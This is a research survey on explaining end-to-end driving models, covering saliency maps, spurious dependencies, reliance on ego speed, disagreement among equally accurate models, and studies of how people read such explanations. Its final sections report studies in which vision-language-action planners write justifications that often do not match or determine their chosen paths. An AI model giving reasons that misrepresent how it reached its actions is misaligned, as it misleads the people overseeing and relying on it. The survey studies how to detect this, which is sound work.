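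Neural networks of reasonable size can vary between the baseline and the actual input the way planner Q does. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for such models, no way of reading the values is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the output responds to a change in an input. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish how many trained driving models behave like planner Q, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images. They recommend the approach that worked for the van, which is to decide which change matters and then run the model on it, many times if necessary. The theorem doesn't rule out using plain gradients for very small changes, but replacing a van with a barrier is a larger change.

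### The brake-indicator case

Policy C has a spurious dependence on the van. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known illustration of such a dependence. A network learning to drive from images that include the dashboard learns to brake when a dashboard lamp is on, but the lamp lights up only once the driver brakes. A second network, trained on the same images with the dashboard masked out, has to learn from the road and drives well.

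The lamp predicts braking well in training because each stop lasts many frames. Suppose a stop takes 100 frames and the lamp comes on in the second. The rule "brake if the lamp is on" is then right in 99 frames and wrong only in the first. But it is in the first frame that the driver reacts to a pedestrian. On the road, the network has to react by itself, and because the lamp stays off until the car brakes, a network that follows this rule never begins to brake.

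*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the driver's braking and the lit lamp. De Haan and colleagues point out that an intervention, such as switching the lamp on by hand, wouldn't change the human driver's braking. It would change the network's braking, so the lamp influences the model's output without being a cause in the scene.

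De Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on five simulated tasks, not on a car trained with dashboard images. The tasks were MountainCar (in which a car has to get up a hill), a one-legged hopping robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In each, they gave one network the expert's previous action as an extra input, either as a number or as a symbol drawn on the screen. In Pong, this network predicted the expert's moves on held-out data better than a network without the symbol, but it scored lower when it played. Across the tasks, networks with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as networks without it, or never did as well.

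For driving, they reproduce results by Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One of them also received the car's recent path. Perplexity measures how badly a network predicts the recorded driving, so lower is better:

| Network | Perplexity on held-out recordings | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
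| Without recent path | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted better and drove worse, as one would expect from the lamp story. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence, but the result has another possible explanation. Once a network drives by itself, its small errors take the car into situations that the recordings don't contain, and the network may fail there whatever inputs it relies on. The evidence would be stronger if someone had also given the network a false recent path and seen its driving change.

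Researchers still disagree about which explanation is right. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes the failures to this kind of feedback rather than to causal confusion. It also describes two well-known driving cases: the inertia problem, in which a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped, and the copycat problem, in which a network that receives recent observations learns to repeat its last action. It concludes that such failures remain a hazard of imitation learning, whatever they are called, and that none of the specific fixes has carried over from one case to another.

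A saliency map would be very useful in the brake-indicator case, because a highlighted dashboard lamp looks wrong to anyone who knows what the lamp does. The inertia problem is harder to spot because the speed usually reaches the network as a number, which a map of the image can't highlight. Policy C is also hard to spot, because the van looks like a good reason to stop.

### Planners that rely on their own speed

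The clearest evidence that an input outside the image can dominate a plan comes from the car's own speed. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, tested VAD, an end-to-end planner that receives camera images along with the ego vehicle's speed and other motion data. They changed one kind of input at a time and compared the plans with the recorded drives in nuScenes. This is an open-loop test, meaning that the plan never moves the car. In the results below, the error is the average distance between planned and recorded positions, and the last column gives the share of plans that ran into the edge of the road:

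| Change to the input | Error (m) | Collisions (%) | Road edge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| All camera images blank | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 | 1.71 | 2.83 |
| Speed raised by half | 3.20 | 3.08 | 7.01 |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98 | 1.23 |

With blank images, the planner could no longer detect any objects, and its error rose by 9 centimetres. A small network that received only the car's motion and the driving command had an error of 0.35 metres, slightly lower than VAD's.

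The small effect of blanking the cameras is more troubling than the large errors after a change in the speed input, because every plan has to start from the current speed. If a car is travelling at 8 metres per second and its planner receives a value of 4, the plan will fall about 4 metres short after one second, whatever the cameras show.

Even that result depends on the test. In 73.9% of the nuScenes data the car drives straight ahead, so continuing at the same speed is usually close to what the driver did. Averages over such data therefore reveal little about the few scenes in which the cameras matter. Blanking the cameras barely changed the standard error measure, but it raised the collision rate by more than half and the rate of running into the road edge by exactly half, both from low starting values, so VAD evidently does use its cameras.

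*Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) added a closed-loop test, in which the plan moves a simulated car and so affects the next image. The model, Impromptu-VLA, receives a front-camera image and text describing the car's motion over the past three seconds. Without the image, the open-loop error rose by only 7.1%, while the closed-loop safety score fell by 14.6%. He, Lu and colleagues conclude that interactive driving depends more on vision than the open-loop error suggests.

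That conclusion is plausible, but the safety score is a rough measure. Severely reducing the image's resolution lowered the score by 31.5%, about twice as much as removing the image, and shuffling the image features in large blocks raised it by 8.0%. The model also crashed in 76.6% of the runs with its camera working normally, which left little room for its safety to get worse.

Neither study shows whether a planner fails to detect an obstacle or detects it but doesn't avoid it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo et al., 2026) separated these two failures in Alpamayo 1.5, using pairs of simulated scenes that differ only in whether a stationary obstacle stands in the lane. A simple classifier could tell from the model's internal visual features whether the obstacle was there, with a score of 0.998, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle,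 so the information was in the network but had too little effect on the plan.

They then removed one input at a time in 120 recorded clips. Removing the history of the car's own motion changed the planned distance along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. In another 120 clips with unusual events, such as roadworks and dense crowds of pedestrians, the ratio was about twelve. The cameras mattered relatively much more for sideways movement, so an attention map might be a fair guide to this model's steering but not to its braking.

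As with VAD, a strong response to the ego vehicle's own motion isn't a fault in itself. In the more telling test, Cercola and colleagues took a vehicle already driving ahead of the ego vehicle and either let it drive on or made it stop. In the 24 scenes where avoiding the stopped vehicle required braking, the model slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with the version where the vehicle drove on, but still hit it in 13 of them. It hit none when they steered the planning process away from the obstacle without changing any of the model's parameters, so the model could produce a suitable plan but usually didn't do so by itself.

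In those 13 scenes, a map that marked the stopped car would have been right about its influence, which was real but too weak.

Language models that answer questions about driving scenes behave similarly. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that when the prompt states the ego vehicle's speed, the models' numerical estimates follow that figure much more closely than the speed of the vehicle they are asked about. When the prompt stated a false speed, their scores fell below a random baseline.

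### Real influence, wrong reason

Measuring influence more carefully doesn't solve the problem of spurious dependence, because a spurious dependence is a real one. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, make this the starting point of a method for auditing planners. They remove each detected object from the planner's internal list and record how far the plan moves. They then compare this influence with a separate estimate of whether the object could physically matter:

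```
plausibility = detection confidence · max(overlap with the car's path, urgency) · class weight
suspicion    = influence · (1 − plausibility)
```

Urgency is high if the object and the car would soon collide. Suspicion also rises if an object's influence varies with the weather or time of day, though that factor is omitted here. The method treats any object with high enough plausibility as not suspicious.

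To test the method, Guo and colleagues wrote a simple planner that brakes for vehicles and pedestrians in its way, but also for mailboxes at the roadside. Mailboxes had a higher average influence (0.84) than vehicles in or entering the car's path (0.76). Flagging the most influential objects as suspect gave a precision of 0.34, so about two thirds of the flagged objects were false positives. The combined suspicion score, which multiplies influence by one minus plausibility, reached a precision of 0.95. With the average influences above, a mailbox with a plausibility of 0.06 gets a suspicion of 0.84 × 0.94 = 0.79, and a vehicle with a plausibility of 0.78 gets 0.76 × 0.22 = 0.17, which the method then sets to zero.

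This success is partly due to the test's design. The spurious objects were mostly stationary things beside the road, which is exactly the kind of object the plausibility formula detects.

Guo and colleagues also audited SparseDrive, a real end-to-end planner, on 81 frames from nuScenes. On average, a plausible road user had 9.5 times the influence of an implausible one, which is a good sign for the planner. In individual frames, however, the most influential implausible road user moved the plan as far as a genuine cause did. Removing these implausible road users changed the usual open-loop error by less than 0.1 metres, so measuring that error would not have revealed their influence.

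Real frames have no labels for what should matter, so "implausible" here means implausible according to the formula. The formula gives almost no weight to road users beside or behind the car. A child standing still on the pavement would score close to zero, even though a careful driver might well slow down. An ambulance approaching from behind might also score close to zero. Judging an influence to be wrong requires a view of how the car should drive, which neither a map nor a removal test provides.

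### Equally accurate models, different explanations

Policies A, B and C would all match the human driver in recordings where the vehicles ahead have their brake lights on and barriers are rare. Statisticians call a collection of such models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The set contains every model whose error comes within a chosen margin ε of a reference model's, usually the best one found:

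```
Rashomon set = { f : error(f) < error(reference) + ε }
```

*Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) measured how much explanations vary within such sets. Its models predict what the ego vehicle is doing, for instance going straight at normal speed, but don't control it. Their input is a description of a nuScenes scene in terms such as "close" or "moving towards". Each explanation identifies the object that best accounts for the action and ranks that object's features by importance, using SHAP.

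They trained two types of models, varying only the random choices made during training within each type. All 100 gradient-boosted decision tree models, which process one object at a time, performed within 2% of each other. Of the 116 graph neural networks, which process the whole scene, 32 performed close enough to the best one to be included.

To compare the rankings, Spieker and colleagues used Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the models rank the features identically and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. For m models and n features,

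```
W = 12 S / (m² (n³ − n))
```

where S measures how far the features' rank totals spread around their mean. Suppose three models rank distance, position and direction of movement as (1, 2, 3), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3). The totals are 4, 6 and 8, so S = 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 and W = 96/216, or about 0.44. These are the averages for the real models:

| Models | All predictions | Correct predictions only |
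|---|---|---|
| 100 tree models | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 32 graph networks | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A prediction counts as correct here if the model picked the object that human annotators marked as relevant. Random rankings by 32 models would give a W of about 0.03 on average, so the graph networks' 0.07 is hardly better than chance. It corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.04 between two of these networks, compared with 0.31 between two of the tree models.

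The figure for correct predictions is harder to interpret because W tends to be higher when fewer rankings are compared. It is always 1 if only one network picked the right object, and even two random rankings give 0.5 on average. The highest value among the graph networks' correct predictions was exactly 1.00. Some of the rise from 0.07 to 0.14 may therefore come from scenes in which few networks were correct.

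W also treats all positions in the ranking alike. The tree models had 42 features and the graph networks had 45, and most of them probably matter little, so their order may be close to arbitrary. When Spieker and colleagues compared only which features ranked highest, agreement was much better, at 0.6 to 0.9 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the graph networks, this agreement fell as they included more features. A short explanation that names only the one or two most important features would therefore vary considerably less than the W values suggest.

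The study has other limits, several of which Spieker and colleagues acknowledge. It covers one dataset, one kind of tree model and one design of graph network, and a different margin ε would have admitted different models. Many features, such as distance and relative position, also overlap in meaning, and models can divide importance between them differently while behaving much the same. Nobody has yet run the same comparison on a large set of equally accurate end-to-end driving models, though the five versions of QEANet that Jost and colleagues trained showed similar differences in which neighbours helped.

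Spieker and colleagues conclude from their results that we should give up the idea of one true rationale for each prediction and ask instead what reasons a good model could have. But disagreement between models doesn't make any one model's explanation false. If one network stops for the van's brake lights and another for its distance, a different explanation is true of each. Some of the reasons may also be equally good. A person on a crossing and a ball rolling into the road are both reasons to stop, and Spieker and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the models differ in this harmless way or because some of them learned something wrong.

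An accident investigator still needs to know why the model in that particular car failed to brake, and the other 31 networks have no bearing on that. The disagreement matters when someone uses one model's map to learn about traffic, such as which road users people respond to at junctions. It also matters after retraining, because an engineer who had established that the old planner followed policy A would have to switch off the van's lights and bring out the barrier again to test the new one.

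## What people learn from these pictures

An engineer who doubts what a bright van on a saliency map means can change the van and run the model again. A passenger sees the picture for a moment and has to guess what the car will do next. An accident investigator may have only the recording of a single drive. Researchers have tested such pictures on people in cars, in simulators and online, but they have often measured whether people like or trust the pictures, which is little evidence of whether people can predict what the model will do.

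### Displays for passengers

In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) took passengers out on real roads and used mixed reality to add displays to their view. The perception display marked the buses, bicycles and pedestrians that an algorithm had recognised. The attention display was a heat map, and a third display combined the two. Each appeared either all the time or only in risky situations, which makes six conditions. MIT CSAIL, one researcher's laboratory, counts seven, so the seventh was presumably a ride without any display.

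The perception display increased passengers' trust, sense of safety and situational awareness (knowing what is going on around the car) without adding to their mental workload. MIT CSAIL adds that passengers were less anxious when this display was shown constantly, and that the combined display, shown occasionally, also made them more confident in the car's decisions.

However, the heat map marked hazardous areas and came from a separate network trained on data from car crashes. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) mentions that a person secretly drove the car, so there was no driving model for the heat map to explain. Passengers therefore became more confident in the car's decisions after seeing pictures that had no connection with how the driver made those decisions.

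*Human-centric Intelligibility for Automated Vehicles* (Kim and Kim, 2025) concludes from this line of work that passengers need to understand what the car is doing rather than why. It also reports that perception displays improved trust and awareness more than "abstract attention heatmaps". If the heatmaps were the same hazard maps, the comparison shows which style of display suits passengers better, but not how they would react to a driving model's own attention map.

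More trust isn't always better. The safety driver who assumed that the robotaxi had detected the cyclist trusted it too much. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) argue in *TimelyTale* that explanations should calibrate trust, so that passengers trust the car as much as its abilities justify and no more.

A perception display can in principle lower trust when lower trust is warranted. Colley (2021) points out that passengers can see when the car labels an object wrongly or keeps changing the label. In an online study of 32 people with a simulated ride, showing the car's labels in augmented reality reduced mental workload and increased situation awareness. But such a display shows only what the car has recognised, and as Cercola and colleagues found, a planner can register an obstacle and still drive into it.

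Simulator studies also suggest that people can want information that doesn't help them. In Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, 39 drivers preferred more information but may have reacted more slowly to hazards when they got it. In *AR4CAD*, a study with 18 people, trust depended strongly on seeing the car's decisions and information about other road users.

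Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, distinguishes explanations of what the car perceives, what that means and what will happen next. The explanations helped participants attend to the important objects and understand what these meant for the car. Participants were more satisfied with explanations of what would happen next when the display came with sound. These findings are useful to designers, but satisfaction with a forecast doesn't show whether participants could have made it themselves.

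### Predicting a model's output

Researchers have directly tested how well people can predict what an image classifier will do. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a trained network would recognise the cat or the horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's results. The network had found the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported one that wasn't there in the other three. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps of the examples. Participants earned 50 pence for each correct prediction.

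People with saliency maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045). Over 14 photographs, that is about 8.5 correct predictions instead of 7.7, while coin tosses would average 7. The maps helped participants name some features that the network was sensitive to, but knowing that a network responds to a horse's legs doesn't tell you whether the legs in a new photograph are enough for it to recognise a horse. This may be why the maps improved predictions so little.

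Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a larger experiment of this kind, with 1,150 people, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Participants learned about a classifier from examples, with or without saliency maps, and then tried to predict its answers. A control group saw maps of whatever stands out to the eye in an image, computed without the classifier (*Sparks of Explainability*, 2025). This control is valuable because any picture with bright patches might make people look more carefully.

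Saliency maps helped people with two of three tasks. People were better able to predict a deliberately biased classifier's decisions on photographs of huskies and wolves, and to learn how a classifier told two very similar types of leaf apart. The maps did not help them understand why a classifier kept confusing certain images.

That last task is the closest to what an accident investigator does. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, suggests that maps fail here because they look almost identical for right and wrong answers. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces* proposes recording a continuous history of a car's actions and explanations for investigators. Such a record would probably have limited use if the explanations were heat maps. Keeping the sensor data and the exact version of the model would be better, because an investigator could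 then remove a pedestrian from the scene and run the model again.

Müller reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for image classification and related tasks. Of these, 47 compared having a map with having none:

| Outcome | Share of the 47 studies |
|---|---|
| Maps helped | 55.3% |
| Maps made no difference | 70.2% |
| Maps did harm | 29.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a study could report different outcomes for different conditions or measures. They don't reflect effect size, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis.

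In several studies, maps made people more likely to agree with a classifier's wrong answers. People tend to infer that the classifier is right when the map highlights a sensible part of the image. This is a particular concern in driving, where a passenger who sees a pedestrian highlighted may likewise conclude that the car has the situation under control.

### Finding faults

Saliency maps have the strongest case as a tool for developers. Müller found the most consistent benefits in tasks where people had to detect a bias or a bug. In interviews, professional developers said they used maps to form and test ideas about which features a network relied on, and to notice when it attended to something unreasonable. In experiments where people decided whether to recommend a classifier for sale, maps made them less likely to recommend a biased one, although they didn't reject it completely.

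The maps helped when the classifier relied on a spurious correlation, but not when its training labels were wrong, when some of its parameters had been reset or when the images were unlike its training data. In those three cases, participants mostly ignored the maps and went by the classifier's answers. The interviews also revealed a risk that experts would stop looking for more bugs once a few examples had convinced them that they had found one.

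It also matters whether the developer knows what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), researchers built spurious signals into the training data and checked whether the explanations revealed them. They also ran a user study and warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. They conclude that explanations can reveal a visible signal if the practitioner knows about it in advance, but that the tested methods could not reliably reveal an unknown one.

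*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some methods may also reveal unknown signals. But its evidence is an automatic score, which doesn't establish that a person looking at the pictures would notice anything.

Automatic scoring can still be useful to developers because it covers far more images than a person can look at. *Attention IoU* (2025) used it on classifiers of celebrity photographs. The attention maps showed that the "blond hair" classifier had a spurious connection with the label "male" that was not present in the dataset's labels.

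For driving models, this suggests that maps are good at showing when a model relies on something that looks absurd, such as a dashboard lamp, but not when it relies on something that looks sensible, such as a van it uses as a substitute for a red light.

### How people explain a car's behaviour

At the University of Edinburgh, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, studied what people say when they explain driving themselves. They made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, with one car in blue. In one of them, the blue car brakes sharply when a ball rolls onto the road, and then a child appears from behind a truck. Each of 54 participants watched seven animations and answered four questions about each:

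- **Description:** what did the car do?
- **Purpose:** why did it take these actions over others to reach its goal?
- **Mechanism:** how did the scene influence it to take these actions?
- **Counterfactual:** what changes to the scene would make it act differently?

Half of the participants read throughout that the blue car was self-driving, and the other half only that it was a car. A second group of 382 people then rated the answers to the last three questions. Each person rated 13 answers about one animation on quality, trust and how much the answers mentioned the car's goals, other road users or the road layout.

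Of the 986 answers in the second part, 73% combined at least two kinds of explanation, such as a mechanism (the car saw the crossing) and a purpose (it stopped to let people cross). Even when the question asked only for a description, 38% of 361 answers contained wording that implied a purpose. Gyevnar and colleagues report that purposes were the only kind of explanation people often added to descriptions. Their 38% figure may be somewhat too high because they searched for set phrases, and the most common one, "wait to", can be a plain description.

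Raters gave answers about purposes and answers about mechanisms almost the same quality scores, slightly higher than those for counterfactual answers (by 0.09 and 0.10 respectively in the statistical model). The differences in trust were even smaller. Whatever the question, answers that seemed to mention the car's goals got better ratings, and this feature predicted both quality and trust better than any other. It made no difference whether the explainer had been told that the car drove itself.

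The low scores for counterfactual answers may be partly due to the question. Any change that would alter the car's behaviour counted as an answer, even if the new behaviour wasn't sensible. One poorly rated answer was that the car could have kept going and perhaps hit the people on the crossing, which does little to explain why it stopped.

A heat map shows at most that something in a certain place mattered, not a purpose or a mechanism. One participant's answer to the mechanism question was similarly limited: "It was influenced a bit by the zebra crossing." Raters gave it 2 out of 5. Another answer about the same scene, rated 4.78, said that two pedestrians were waiting and that the car stopped to let them cross. Longer answers generally got higher ratings, which probably explains part of the gap, but this answer also supplied what the map leaves out.

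If people mention purposes when asked only to describe a car's movements, they will probably also assume a purpose when they see a pedestrian highlighted in a heat map or a thick line drawn to a cyclist. They may then believe that the car is slowing down to protect the pedestrian when the model is responding to something else in the same pixels. Nobody in the Edinburgh study saw a heat map, so this remains untested.

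Stating a purpose in words wouldn't necessarily make the explanation true. The participants had only the animations, with no model behind them, and still produced explanations that others found satisfying. Gyevnar and colleagues did not test whether explanations that mention purposes help people predict a car's behaviour. They also warn that after an accident, a company could describe a car as if it were a person to draw attention away from the car's designers. Explanations generated from a planner with explicit goals could at least name goals that the planner has.

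### Agreement with human gaze

Some researchers judge a saliency map by how well it matches where people look. The comparison uses only the map and the gaze recording, so it can't show whether the map describes the model correctly, even though experienced drivers usually look at what matters. Suppose drivers spend 70% of their time looking at a pedestrian and 30% looking at the road, and the map divides importance the same way. The map matches their gaze perfectly, but if painting out the pedestrian leaves the braking command unchanged, the map is wrong about the model.

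Conversely, if a network steers by the grass at the roadside, a faithful map of it will agree poorly with human gaze. Agreement with gaze therefore measures a map's plausibility, and a developer who chose the saliency method that agreed best might end up with the one that best hides such faults.

People don't find a real driver's gaze especially plausible. *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations* (2017) describes an online test in which viewers watched a driving clip overlaid with two gaze maps, one from the driver in the car and the other from people who had watched the recording in a laboratory. Viewers preferred the driver's map in only 29% of 736 trials. They chose a neural network's prediction of where people would look over the laboratory maps more often, in 41% of 462 trials.

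The only map that recorded where the driver had looked was the least popular of the three. It may have included glances at things unrelated to driving, which the laboratory maps largely left out. The laboratory maps could therefore be a better guide to where a driver should look, even though they are a worse record of where this driver looked.

Asking people which saliency map they prefer has the same weakness. In *AIM* (2025), 107 people compared maps from a standard image classifier with maps from a version trained to focus on relevant regions, and chose the second kind 70.7% of the time. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated whether maps gave enough information to understand a classifier's decision and whether they trusted its answer. A participant could give the highest rating on both questions without being able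 to predict the classifier's output for another image.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) object in *Where, What, Why* that gaze maps show where human drivers look but not what they are looking at or why. A driver may look at a red light to obey the rules and at a cyclist to avoid a collision. The researchers added written labels to 69,980 moments from driving videos to supply the missing information. A language model drafted the reasons and human experts corrected them, so the reasons are plausible accounts of why someone would look there, not the drivers' own explanations.

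### Warnings that nobody has to interpret

A saliency map can also be useful without anyone looking at it. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, use maps from a steering network to warn that the car may be about to leave the road. The system works like this:

1. Compute a saliency map for every image in the training set. The method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to several copies of the image, computes the gradient of the steering value for each copy and averages the results.
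2. Reduce each map to one number. Stocco and colleagues tried the map's average brightness, its change since the previous frame, and the error of an autoencoder that had learned to reproduce maps from normal driving.
3. Fit a probability distribution to these numbers and choose a threshold according to how many false alarms are acceptable.
4. While the car drives, give a warning when the number crosses the threshold.

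The researchers tested ThirdEye on lane-keeping networks in a driving simulator, with more than 350 failures. Some were caused by bad weather or lighting, and others by deliberate damage to the networks. ThirdEye predicted up to 98% of the failures, up to three seconds in advance. It did better than SelfOracle, an earlier system that examines only the camera images. Its advantage was largest for the damaged networks, which makes sense because damaging a network doesn't change the camera images. On a score that also accounts for false alarms, ThirdEye improved on SelfOracle by up to 49%.

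As the paper prints the formula, one of the three numbers, the change since the previous frame, is the average of the signed differences at each pixel. If all the importance moves from the left lane line to the right one, the number is zero because the drop of 1 on the left cancels the rise of 1 on the right. The autoencoder could still detect such a shift if it never happened in normal driving.

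Before ThirdEye, *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) reported promising preliminary results for the idea. After ThirdEye, Cultrera and colleagues found that attention maps helped identify failed drives when the camera frames did not.

To warn a driver, the maps only have to change in a recognisable way before the car fails. They don't need to look right to a person or give a reason. The warning doesn't tell the driver what is wrong, but three seconds' notice may be more valuable than an explanation.

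ThirdEye can miss faults that the network learned from its training data, because it uses the same data to define which maps are normal. If a model had learned to stop for the van instead of the red light, it would have produced thousands of maps with a bright van in training, so another such map would not set off an alarm.

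## Explanations that try to state the cause

"The car stopped because the light was red" identifies a property of the scene (the light's colour) and the direction of its effect. It also implies that the car would have driven on at a green light. Heat maps and attention lines don't specify the property, the direction of its effect or the alternative action. Researchers have tried to provide this information through written sentences, edited images, records of a planner's search and concepts found inside a network. A clear explanation can still be wrong about the model, so it matters how researchers checked it.

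### Sentences aligned with the controller's attention

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) trained one network to drive and another to explain the driving in words. They distinguish introspective explanations, which draw on the driving network's internal state, from rationalisations, which only justify what the car did. Their driving network, or controller, works much like Kim and Canny's but predicts acceleration and changes of course. After training it, they froze its parameters and trained the explainer to produce a description ("the car stops") and a reason ("because the light is red").

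The explainer receives the controller's two outputs along with features from the video. Kim and colleagues tried three ways of selecting these features:

- With strong alignment, the explainer uses the features exactly as the controller's attention weighted them.
- With weak alignment, it computes its own attention weights, and training penalises it for departing from the controller's.
- For rationalisations, it computes its own weights without any penalty.

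If c_i is the controller's weight on region i and e_i is the explainer's, the penalty for weak alignment is proportional to

```
Σ_i c_i (log c_i − log e_i)
```

Suppose the controller gives a van 0.8 of its attention and the road 0.2. The sum is 0 if the explainer does the same, 0.19 if it gives each 0.5, and 1.36 if it gives the van 0.1 and the road 0.9.

The training sentences came from BDD-X, a dataset that the researchers built for this purpose. It covers 77 hours of dashcam video and more than 26,000 actions. Annotators imagined they were driving instructors and wrote what the driver was doing and why. They could only infer the reasons from the video, and the drivers were people, so BDD-X contains plausible reasons for human driving but no information about why a network acts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can currently collect true explanations of the controller for comparison.

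They scored the explanations in two ways. CIDEr-D measures how closely the wording matches the annotators' reasons. In a separate test on 250 clips, an explanation counted as correct if at least two of three judges accepted it. The sparsity setting in the results below controls how strongly training pushed the controller to concentrate its attention on a few regions:

| Explainer | Sparsity setting | CIDEr-D | Judged correct |
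|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | 0 | 61.99 | 64.0% |
| Strong alignment | 0 | 62.24 | not rated |
| Strong alignment | 100 | 66.09 | 62.4% |
| Weak alignment | 0 | 64.19 | not rated |
| Weak alignment | 100 | 69.52 | 66.0% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that grounding explanations in the controller's state improves them, but with the same sparsity setting, alignment adds only 0.25 or 2.2 points to CIDEr-D. Most of the gain appears only with the sparser controller, which has a slightly higher average error in acceleration (2.68 m/s², compared with 2.29). The judges preferred weak alignment to rationalisation by a margin of only five clips out of 250.

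Both scores measure plausibility. A controller might learn to stop for vans because vans tend to stop at red lights. Annotators would have written "because the light is red" for many of these stops, so the explainer would learn to produce that sentence whenever the controller attends to a van and stops. The sentence would be false even if the two attention maps matched perfectly, because the controller never responded to the light.

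Alignment does help in some cases. In one clip, the controller attended to the vehicle in front, and the aligned explainers' text described this vehicle as moving slowly. The rationalising explainer's text left this out and described the car as turning right. To confirm the aligned explanation, someone would have to remove the slow vehicle and see whether the controller accelerates. Kim and colleagues left even causal filtering, a simpler step, to future work.

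### Reasons written before the car moves

In BDD-X-style models, the explainer runs alongside the controller, and deleting its sentence would not change the driving. Many vision-language-action models instead write out their reasoning first, then use that text as one of the inputs for computing a path. The text can then affect the path, but it doesn't necessarily do so. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some designs produce the text and path from shared visual features, without making the path depend explicitly on the text. Developers choose such designs partly for speed, because writing out long reasoning takes too much time on the road.

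Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that reasoning can improve a model's driving without reflecting how the model chose its action. They tested Alpamayo on 200 scenes before and after further training by reinforcement learning. The training often made the path more accurate even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

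Under the paper's strictest definition, reasoning is faithful only if it determines the decision, so overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" should make the path turn right. The paper considers this impractical to train for and trains for consistency instead. Its planner writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre, and then outputs a path. A second model, Pinocchio, checks five pairs for consistency, such as the description with the image and the path with the justification, and the planner earns a reward for passing.

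These are results for driving scenes in Germany, with Google's Gemini as the judge:

| Training | Path error | All five pairs consistent | Path fits the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 6.117 | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| With a reward for accurate paths | 4.169 | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| With rewards for accuracy and consistency | 4.324 | 61.4% | 71.1% |

A justification that doesn't fit the path can't have produced that path. Even the most consistent planner therefore gave unfaithful justifications in more than a quarter of scenes, allowing for some errors by the judge. The other justifications could still be unfaithful, because a planner could choose its path directly from the image and write a matching reason separately. Foutter and colleagues make the same point, calling consistency necessary but not sufficient.

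Gemini also supplied the labels that Pinocchio learned from, so some of the improvement may come from learning what Gemini accepts. In a check on 100 examples, Gemini's judgments matched those of the majority of four human annotators 87 to 95% of the time, depending on the pair.

For a harder test, Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to paint hazards into 66 scenes, including fires, falling cyclists and vehicles coming the wrong way. The consistency-trained planner chose an appropriate path in 31.8% of scenes and gave appropriate reasoning in 18.2%, but the two matched in only 7.6%. They report this as 1.6 times the result for Alpamayo 1.5, which is five scenes compared with three. It is more informative that the planner chose an appropriate path in 21 scenes but its written reasoning explained that choice in only five.

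In October 2026, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues reported the missing intervention on four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the scene fixed and edited each model's reasoning before the model computed its path. For example, they changed a sentence about moving left around a truck on the right into one about moving right around a truck on the left. In other tests they inserted a decision from a different scene, replaced the reasoning with meaningless tokens or deleted it.

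A model might also react to any change of wording, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

```
effect of meaning = path change after the edit − path change after a paraphrase
```

If the reversed sentence moves the path by 0.5 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.4, only 0.1 metres count as an effect of meaning. Across models and benchmarks, changing the meaning moved the path little compared with blanking the cameras. For Alpamayo 1.5, one of the four models, Cercola and colleagues had found that blanking the cameras changes the planned distance far less than removing the car's motion history does. So the meaning of this model's written reasons probably has very little influence on how far it plans to drive.

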